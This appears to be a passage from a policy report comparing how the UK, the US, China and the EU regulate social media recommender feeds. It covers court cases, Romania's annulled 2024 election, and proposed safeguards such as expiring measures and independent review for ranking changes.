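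These tools help only people who use them, and the duty has been slow to take effect. Ofcom was still proposing guidance on the assessments in July 2026. The proposal would give existing Category 1 companies three months after the guidance is final to complete their first assessment, according to LexBlog's *UK online safety update* (2026).

Category 1 services must also take into account the importance of free democratic debate when deciding how to treat political posts, and must apply their systems in the same way to a wide range of opinions. A company that responded to a bad release by demoting hostile posts from only one party would risk breaching this duty.

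#### Where British enforcement stands

Most of the recent action concerns children. Ofcom increased its scrutiny of TikTok and YouTube in May after they failed to explain how they would make their recommender feeds safe for children (Ofcom, 2026). In June the UK government announced a social media ban for under-16s and restrictions on risky features. In a letter titled *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*, Ofcom's head of online safety reminded companies that these plans did not suspend their existing duties (Griffiths, 2026).

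On 16 November the government laid further code amendments before Parliament. In the ministerial statement *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) says the amendments would keep suspected illegal content out of children's feeds while a company assesses it. *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) lists one new code, on detecting illegal material, and changes to four existing codes. All of these deal with illegal content or the protection of children, so the gap for adults remains.

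People who helped to shape the Act told a House of Lords inquiry in November that Ofcom was using it too cautiously. In the transcript of their evidence, the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the former minister Jeremy Wright said the law allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped to develop the Act's approach, said Ofcom had concentrated on measures the Act names explicitly, such as takedowns and age checks. The committee's chair noted that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the protections for children took effect.

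In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the lawyer Smith (2026) argues that companies must be able to predict what the law requires of them, and that vague duties endanger users' freedom of expression. Smith also warns against writing rules with only large algorithmic platforms in mind. The government once estimated that 80% of the 25,000 British providers covered by the law had fewer than ten employees. That is a good argument against giving every discussion forum the same duties as TikTok, but it doesn't rule out a precise duty for the few services that run large ranking experiments.

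### The United States: no federal duty, and two strong defences

No American federal law requires a platform to assess a ranking change, monitor it after release or undo it if it proves harmful. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can act against one that misleads investors. Both are more likely to act over a false statement about a feed than over the ranking itself. A company that promises to stop recommending political groups and fails to do so may therefore face more legal risk than one that never made the promise.

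Two laws protect companies from broader claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prohibits treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The First Amendment to the Constitution restricts the government's power to interfere with speech, including a private company's choices about which speech to present.

#### What the courts have decided

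*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices merely to improve the balance of public debate. A law ordering Facebook to demote insults would face the same objection.

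The majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no standards of its own. Few real feeds are that simple, since companies such as X also choose the ranking weights and demote or filter some posts.

Two months later, a federal appeals court used the Supreme Court's reasoning against TikTok in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A mother had sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. The court reasoned that if recommendations are the company's own speech, Section 230 does not protect them, because it covers only other people's information. It allowed the claims based on the recommendations to continue without deciding whether TikTok was liable.

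Another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). A white supremacist murdered the plaintiff's father and eight other people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. She argued that Facebook's ranking had helped radicalize the killer. The court held that arranging and recommending posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 barred her claims. It also found that she had not adequately alleged that Facebook caused her injuries. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in October 2025, which left the two courts in conflict.

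*Patterson v. Meta* (2025) arose from the murder of ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Families and survivors argued that several platforms had designed addictive products that fed the gunman racist material. A state appeals court dismissed the claims by three votes to two. The majority relied on Section 230, and added that if the recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them. The dissenting judges thought the claims concerned a defective product, not publishing.

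The two defences leave a plaintiff few ways to succeed. The company can invoke Section 230 if a recommendation counts as someone else's information, or the First Amendment if it counts as the company's own expression. A plaintiff can try to show that the feed only reacted to users' behaviour and expressed nothing, but a court that follows *M.P.* would still treat the recommendations as publishing.

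Causation is also hard to prove. Experiments that measure average effects can't show whether a feed caused a particular person to commit murder, and the plaintiff has the burden of proof.

#### State laws on feeds

Several states have focused on children's feeds. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act bars platforms from giving minors a feed based on their personal data without a parent's consent. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged it. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the feed rules as a whole, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how the particular algorithm works, but it blocked a rule about displaying like counts. Starting in January 2027, the statute requires companies to take steps to determine users' ages.

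New York passed a similar law in 2024, and its attorney general proposed detailed rules the following year. Neither state's law requires a platform to measure hostile posts. A feed that ranked the same popular arguments for everyone could comply with both laws.

California's legislature also passed a bill on hateful content in 2025, SB 771. It would have exposed large platforms to heavy penalties if their algorithms contributed to violations of the state's civil rights laws, including laws against threats and intimidation. The bill treated running the algorithm as the company's own act, separate from the message in the post. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as premature.

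Even a duty to publish information can fail in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X in its challenge to a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court found that the requirement likely compelled speech on controversial subjects. A rule requiring companies to disclose test results or ranking weights might fare better because the information is factual, but companies would probably challenge it too.

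#### Federal bills and the 2026 verdicts

The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, would require large platforms to take reasonable care in designing, testing and running their recommenders to prevent foreseeable bodily injury or death. A platform that broke this duty would lose Section 230's protection, and injured people could sue. Chronological feeds would be exempt.

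The bill comes closer than current federal law to a duty to fix a harmful ranking, but it would not cover a rise in insults without physical injury. Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation and overcome any First Amendment defence. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Two juries found against platforms in March 2026. In Los Angeles, jurors held Meta and YouTube negligent for designing apps that harmed a young woman who had used them compulsively since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law in a case about children's safety. Meta and Google said they would appeal.

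The Los Angeles case offers little help with complaints about polarizing content. Because of Section 230, jurors had to disregard the posts and videos the woman had seen and instead consider features such as endless scrolling. But a claim that a new ranking promoted too many hostile posts depends on what those posts said. The New Mexico case suggests that a claim over misleading public statements is more promising. If a company tells users that a change makes its feed less divisive while its own tests show the opposite, a state attorney general could sue over the statement.

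One federal law does affect a particular recommender, TikTok's. Passed in 2024, it required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the American app or see it banned, and prohibited ByteDance from cooperating with the app on the recommendation algorithm after a sale. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the risk to Americans' data, and did not rely on the fear that China could manipulate the feed. The decision therefore gives the government little support for regulating how an American company ranks political posts.

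### China: regular reviews and direct orders

China has had specific regulations for recommender systems since March 2022. Its Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations apply to personalized feeds, search results, trending lists and several other services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, enforces them with other agencies.

Companies must regularly review their algorithms' models, data and results, and must not use models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. They also need procedures for monitoring security and handling incidents. The rules encourage them to break up runs of similar content, as TikTok's "dispersion" models are meant to do. For a release like release 41, a review of results could in principle cover any harm, including lawful insults seen by adults.

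Users must be able to switch off personalized recommendations easily, or choose a version that doesn't target their personal characteristics. They can also select or delete the labels the system uses to describe their interests. The service has to explain the basic principles and purpose of its algorithm.

Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people have additional duties. They must carry out a security assessment. They must also file details of their algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service, and report any changes to the filed information within ten working days. The CAC published the first 30 entries in August 2022, with short descriptions of how each algorithm worked. These descriptions don't give outsiders enough detail to calculate the effect of a new weight. Because the filing is due after launch, it can't prevent a bad release,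 although the security assessment might.

Fines under the 2022 rules are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), and the power to order corrections or suspend updates to a service matters far more. Since January 2026, an amended Cybersecurity Law has also allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most serious failures to stop prohibited information.

#### Enforcement and political control

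From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China ran a campaign against harmful uses of algorithms. It told platforms to stop pushing large amounts of similar content at users and to prevent manipulation of trending lists. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, later published explanations of how its recommender worked.

In September 2025 the regulator disciplined Weibo, Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu, three large social media services, after finding celebrity gossip and other unwelcome material prominent on their trending lists. It summoned company representatives, warned the companies and set a deadline for corrections. That month it also began a two-month campaign against posts that stirred up hostility between groups, spread panic or encouraged online abuse.

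This campaign dealt with polarizing content more directly than anything in the British codes or American federal law. But it also targeted excessive pessimism, including claims that hard work or education is useless, which someone complaining about unemployment could make without attacking anyone.

The 2022 rules mix user protection with political instructions. They require recommenders to promote "mainstream values" and "positive energy", and companies to display approved kinds of information prominently, for example on front pages and trending lists. Companies can use the same system to demote insults and to demote evidence of official corruption, if the authorities classify that evidence as provoking hostility. Independent researchers can't easily check what kind of posts a platform has demoted, so a fall in angry posts on a Chinese platform is poor evidence that the public has become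 less divided.

A company can ask for an administrative review of a penalty or sue the agency. But courts under Communist Party leadership offer little protection against a politically important order, and a platform that depends on the regulator's goodwill has strong reasons not to sue.

### The three countries compared

| Country | Duty before release | Duty after release | Power to order a change | Right to challenge |
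|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Assess any significant change, mainly for illegal content and harm to children | Reduce the risks found and keep the assessment up to date | Ofcom, within the Act's scope | Appeal to the Upper Tribunal |
| United States | No federal duty. Some states restrict children's feeds | No general federal duty to correct ranking | Courts, if a claim survives Section 230 and the First Amendment | Strong, and companies use it often |
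| China | Security assessment for services that can influence opinion | Regular reviews, and a filing within ten working days of launch | The CAC and other agencies, directly | Exists in law but offers little protection in political cases |

Suppose release 41 had reached all three countries and increased only lawful insults between party supporters. A British platform would have to assess the release if the change was significant, but it could find no rise in illegal content and leave the new weight in place for adults. An American platform could keep the new weight without assessing the release. In China, the CAC could order the company to restore the old weight, and could use the same order to make the company demote criticism of the government.

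## Acting fast and acting fairly

China's regulator can order a ranking change quickly, partly because companies and speakers have little chance to object. The European Union gives them more protection, and its cases take far longer. A hasty remedy could force a platform to alter its product on weak evidence, shrink the audience of people who broke no rules, or leave voters with a feed that favours one side.

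### What the law gives each of them

Before the European Commission fines a platform under the DSA or orders it to end a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 14 days for a reply. The company can also see the Commission's file, except for confidential material and internal documents. After the decision, the company can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The DSA doesn't list interim measures among the decisions that require this hearing, but when the Commission planned to suspend the TikTok Lite rewards, it gave TikTok two days to object.

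Speakers have separate rights under Article 17. A platform that restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or against its terms must give the author a statement of reasons, and demotion counts as a restriction. The statement must describe the restriction, the grounds for it and how to seek redress, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It must also disclose any use of automated tools. On all but the smallest platforms, the author then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the company can't let software alone decide the complaint. An author who is still dissatisfied can go to court or to a certified dispute settlement body. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision doesn't bind the platform.

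This is too slow for most posts. Suppose a post gets half of its views in the first six hours and half of the remaining views in each six hours after that. After a day, only about 6% of its views are still to come, so a complaint that succeeds the next morning restores almost none of the lost views. It may still help later posts if the platform has also penalized the account.

Users and voters get no individual notice when a feed changes. They depend on general rules and on someone applying those rules impartially. These rules include the duties to explain the main ranking criteria and offer a feed without profiling. Courts can sometimes enforce such rules quickly. On 2 October 2025, 27 days before a Dutch general election, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let users disable algorithmic timelines, NL Times reported. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought the case, which Baneke,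 Mandrescu and Wolters (2025) describe as the first successful collective claim under the DSA in the Netherlands.

### A hidden restriction on X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, criticised the European Commission in a post on X. X then hid his account from its search suggestions without telling him, a practice known as shadow banning. Mekić, who paid for an X subscription, sued under the EU's small claims procedure. According to the order of the Court of Amsterdam (2024), he applied on 24 October and represented himself.

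The court ruled on 5 July 2024 that X had broken Article 17. Golunova (2024) reports in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* that X had also failed to give users a single point of contact. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, knew of no earlier ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 and no earlier award of damages under the DSA.

Mekić had claimed $1.87 and waited 255 days for the decision. Few people would go to that trouble, so the ruling matters mainly as a precedent. It is a lower court's judgment and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it shows that a platform can breach the DSA by making an account harder to find, even if it deletes nothing.

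Techdirt objects that Article 17 forces platforms to explain restrictions to trolls, who may behave worse once they know that hardly anyone sees their posts. Article 17 exempts deceptive commercial spam sent in bulk, but not political trolling. This is a real drawback, but a platform can reduce it by naming the rule and the restriction without revealing how its classifier detected the post.

### Whether a new weight triggers these rights

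A change to general ranking weights probably doesn't entitle anyone to a statement of reasons. Article 17 covers restrictions on specific posts or accounts, and a company that changes the weight of replies for everyone has not judged any particular post.

The change can still greatly reduce an innocent author's reach. Suppose a doctor posts an answer to a question about vaccines, and the system predicts a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. With X's weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, the post scores 0.21. If X cut the reply weight to 1 to reduce quarrels, the score would fall to 0.05. The doctor would have no right to be given reasons or to use outside dispute settlement. If the change altered the main ranking criteria, X would have to update its terms and tell users about any significant change to them.

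A classifier that lowers each post's score according to how hostile it seems is a harder case. If the platform's terms prohibit hostile posts, this looks like a demotion under Article 17. If the terms don't mention them, the company could call hostility another ranking factor and avoid giving reasons, even though the author loses just as much reach. The Amsterdam ruling doesn't settle the question, because it concerned X's restriction of one particular account.

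A company could resolve the doubt in the speaker's favour by giving reasons whenever a penalty depends on what a post says. On a service with 100 million new posts a day, demoting 1% of them would then require a million notices daily, nearly all written by software. For a change that applies the same formula to everyone's likes and replies, a public announcement with a date and an estimate of the effect would be more useful than individual notices.

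### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist, was polling at 3% two weeks before Romania's presidential election. He won the first round with 23% after videos promoting him spread widely on TikTok. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result, then annulled it four days later.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | First round of the election |
| 28 November | The court orders a recount after two candidates ask it to annul the result |
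| 29 November | The European Commission formally asks TikTok for information |
| 2 December | The court confirms the result and the runoff planned for 8 December |
| 4 December | Romania's president publishes declassified intelligence on Georgescu's online campaign |
| 5 December | The Commission orders TikTok to preserve evidence |
| 6 December | The court annuls the first round and restarts the whole election |
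| 17 December | The Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok |

The order of 5 December required TikTok to retain information about risks to elections and civic discourse across the EU, according to JURIST's *European Commission orders TikTok to retain information following controversial Romanian election*. It restricted nobody's speech and placed little burden on TikTok, so the Commission could justify it on much weaker evidence than an order to change the feed. The later proceedings concern political advertising, the risk that coordinated or automated accounts manipulate the recommender, and whether TikTok allowed for regional and linguistic features of national elections, as The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* reports.

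#### The case for acting

The Romanian presidency still defends the annulment. Rachieru (2026), in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*, lists its three grounds. One candidate gained a large advantage in exposure from the opaque use of digital technologies, including social media algorithms, and from unlabelled election advertising. The candidate also declared no spending despite heavy publicity.

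The main argument for acting fast is that the runoff was two days away, and removing an elected president later would have been much harder. Fewer than 3,000 votes out of 9.4 million separated second place from third, so even a very small effect could have changed who reached the runoff.

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) supports part of this reasoning. The Commission advises the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, on constitutional law. It argued that campaign rules would lose their force if judges could never remedy a gross violation. In its view, a court must have "genuine and objective doubts" about a result before cancelling it, but requiring proof that the irregularities changed the result would be too strict.

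#### The case that the evidence was too thin

The same report also sets demanding conditions:

- Annulment should be a last resort, based on clearly established facts.
- A court should act on its own initiative only in exceptional circumstances and under clear rules.
- The affected candidates and parties must be able to submit evidence and arguments.
- The decision must identify the violations and the evidence precisely, and must not rest solely on classified intelligence.
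- A candidate's success on social media is not in itself a violation.

The Venice Commission did not judge whether Romania had met these conditions. *The 2024 cancellation of the Romanian presidential elections violated several democratic standards*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, concludes that Romania had not.

The timetable supports that criticism. The court acted on its own initiative and reversed its own decision, and the candidates had only two days to answer the published intelligence. The documents had been declassified, so the court did not literally rely on secret intelligence, but publishing an agency's conclusions doesn't let outsiders check the underlying evidence. Brussels Signal (2025) quotes Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, who found no concrete evidence in the documents of Russian interference. The European Court of Human Rights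 rejected Georgescu's appeal, but it has not applied the right to free elections to presidential votes, so the rejection is little indication of how strong the evidence was.

In November 2026 the presidency itself described the evidence as "incomplete at the time of the ruling", because there had been too little time to verify it. It said later checks had confirmed the court's reasoning, and that Georgescu's rise from 3% to 23% made the effect on the vote evident. The rise alone can't establish that, since it could have come from illegal promotion, real enthusiasm, or polls that missed many of his supporters. The Venice Commission lists Romania among the countries whose law appears to require a probable effect on the result. But the court relied on a broad clause of the constitution and didn't mention the specific article on annulment.

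Albert cites an experiment in which the campaign group Global Witness found that TikTok's "For You" feed strongly favoured Georgescu over his rival Elena Lasconi. It was still unclear whether manipulation or users' own behaviour caused the difference. Telegram groups had also sent material to thousands of volunteers, with instructions to personalize it before posting so that filters would not treat it as spam. Such coordination is not necessarily illegal.

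TikTok later disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The network was dated to December 2024. If that is when the accounts were active, they could not have influenced the November vote.

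TikTok could estimate how much fake accounts increased the reach of Georgescu's videos by ranking videos again without those accounts' likes and comments. If his videos had reached 5 million Romanians, but would have reached only 4.6 million in the second ranking, the fake engagement would explain 8% of their reach. This estimate would not measure how many people changed their vote.

#### Two years later

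The Commission has published no finding on TikTok's handling of the Romanian election. In January 2026 it was still collecting facts, and two Romanian members of the European Parliament called its response "unacceptably slow". Landauro (2026), in *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU’s probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says*, reports that a spokesperson praised TikTok as "extremely cooperative" in February. By then TikTok had changed how it detects and labels political accounts. Romania's telecoms regulator had also run a stress test with platforms in March 2025, before the repeat election in May. TikTok and the regulator were therefore able to prepare better without a ruling.

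The spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed in October that the investigation was continuing. Regnier explained that the Commission had to verify the Romanian allegations before it could open a case (Hodea, 2026, *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*). The Commission is also using evidence from other countries' elections.

The argument in Romania has become harder to settle. AUR published a report of more than 400 pages against the annulment of the 2024 presidential election (Rachieru, 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). President Nicușor Dan then said that Russian interference was not the legal ground for the annulment, but clarified hours later that Russia had tried to manipulate the process. He may not publish a separate report on the annulment (Elbers, 2026, *2024*). The Constitutional Court's current president says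 the decision alerted the world to the risks of digital technologies (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*). Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, called it a black stain on the court's history in an interview (Novacovici and Hera, 2026, *Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*).

Neag and Cristea (2026) report in *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate* that prosecutors also have an open case on the allegation that money the National Liberal Party intended for its own candidate ended up promoting Georgescu. If it is right, one of Georgescu's rivals paid for part of the surge.

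The annulment stopped a possibly unlawful result from taking effect, but the authorities never gave a full public account of the evidence. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) observes that, without clear evidence, each camp has found its own arguments. A political scientist interviewed in Ungureanu and Duca's *Ce am văzut la anularea alegerilor a fost disperarea instituțiilor statului* (2026) said it was still unclear what state institutions knew before the vote. This matters because officials could then have demanded labels on paid videos or questioned the declared spending without cancelling anyone's vote.

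### How long responses took

| Case | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | Formal proceedings to binding commitments | 105 days |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking | Release to a partial fix for political posts | About two years |
| TikTok and Romania | Formal proceedings to October 2026, with no finding | Almost 22 months |
| TikTok's "For You" feed | Formal proceedings to a preliminary finding on "rabbit holes" | Almost 33 months |
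| X's recommender | Formal proceedings to December 2026, still open | Almost three years |

These periods don't measure the same thing. Facebook's includes the time before its staff noticed a problem. A company can also change its own feed without a legal hearing. The preliminary finding on TikTok's feed didn't require the company to change anything.

The right to a hearing explains little of the delay. The minimum reply period is 14 days, about 1.4% of the 33 months in the TikTok case, and the delay came before TikTok had formally received the findings. Investigators needed time to obtain documents and test a system that kept changing. The Commission could shorten this stage without weakening anyone's rights if platforms kept holdout groups and records of every ranking version from the start.

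### Pressure without a formal order

Officials can avoid slow procedures by asking a platform privately to demote something. The people affected may then never learn that the government was involved.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is to challenge government pressure on platforms in US courts. Two states and five social media users argued that federal officials had pressed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury needed to seek a court order. They had not traced particular restrictions to particular officials, and platforms had their own reasons for moderating such posts. The three dissenting justices thought that at least one user had shown enough to have standing.

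The decision did not approve the officials' conduct. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the Court had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But a speaker whose posts a platform has secretly demoted will struggle to show who caused the demotion. If platforms logged every request from officials to change a post's visibility and disclosed it after a short delay, courts could examine whether a request led to a demotion. The delay is useful because immediate disclosure could sometimes endanger a police investigation.

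American officials accuse the EU of openly pressing platforms to censor speech, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy* alleged the US government had done. Vice President JD Vance criticised the Romanian annulment, and in December 2025 the State Department barred former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners from entering the United States, accusing them of putting such pressure on American platforms. The Commission replies that the DSA protects freedom of expression and doesn't let the Commission decide which lawful posts may stay online. Regnier said the TikTok case was not meant to influence an election or favour a candidate.

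The charge is too broad as a description of the law. The DSA gives authors reasons and appeals that American law doesn't, and the fine on X did not concern which posts it allowed or removed. But a duty to reduce vaguely defined risks can encourage a nervous company to demote lawful speech. In August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Breton published a letter warning Musk about the amplification of harmful content. The Commission said Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president or the other commissioners. Although the letter ordered nothing, Musk could reasonably have taken it as pressure over a political interview.

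### Designs that ease the conflict

#### Neutral changes before targeted demotions

A company can respond to an alarm by restoring an old reply weight, limiting how often one account appears, or slowing long chains of reshares. It can apply these measures to every party on the same day, without anyone having to decide which political statements are acceptable. But the measures are imprecise, as Twitter found when its 2020 sharing prompt reduced sharing of every kind. And because they don't entitle individual authors to an explanation, the company should announce them publicly.

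If hostile posts remain unusually common, the company can demote a narrowly defined set of them, such as threats against election workers, and tell each author why. If the danger is immediate, it may have to do this first. When a crowd is gathering, it would be irresponsible to wait and see whether a new reply weight reduces incitement.

#### Thresholds published beforehand

The company should publish how large an increase will trigger action, and which measures it may take, before it knows which party they will affect. Identical criteria can still produce unequal errors. Suppose two parties each publish 5,000 harmless posts during a campaign, and a classifier wrongly flags 2% of one party's and 6% of the other's. The first party loses reach on 100 posts and the second on 300. The company should measure these error rates before the campaign, using reviewers from opposing sides. A difference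 in the number of correctly flagged posts is not evidence of bias, because one party may publish more threats.

#### Measures that expire

If a restriction has an expiry date, the company must justify keeping it as well as imposing it. This matters most after a first alarm, which had only a 14% chance of being correct in the earlier example of 200 comparisons. But Facebook's experience in 2020 suggests that a company may lift its measures while the threat continues. When the date arrives, the company should therefore use fresh data to decide whether to end the restriction or renew it for a limited period.

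#### Prompt independent review

The reviewer needs access to the logs and the power to end a measure, and must not have a role in the ranking team or the government office that reported the problem. During an election, a panel appointed in advance with the agreement of several parties could decide within days. It would review the measure as a whole because it would not have time to hear each author separately. Authors would keep their normal right to complain.

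The invented release 41, which increased hostile posts in two countries, shows how these designs could work together three weeks before a vote:

| Days after the alarm | Action | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Restore the old reply weight in both countries | Same rule for every party, with a public notice |
| 3 | Repeat the measurement and send the logs to the reviewer | Fresh data, and a chance for affected parties to comment |
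| 5 | The reviewer keeps, narrows or ends the measure | A short published decision |
| 7 | Demote threats if they remain above the published threshold | Reasons and a complaint route for each author |
| 14 | Everything ends unless the reviewer renews it | Fresh evidence required for renewal |
| 45 | Publish the results, including the error rates for each party | Outsiders can check whether the alarm was right |

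The company can do all this without waiting for a regulator, because it is changing its own feed. A regulator must meet the legal conditions for an interim order before it can impose the same measures. Its best early step is usually a retention order, like the one TikTok received the day before the Romanian annulment.
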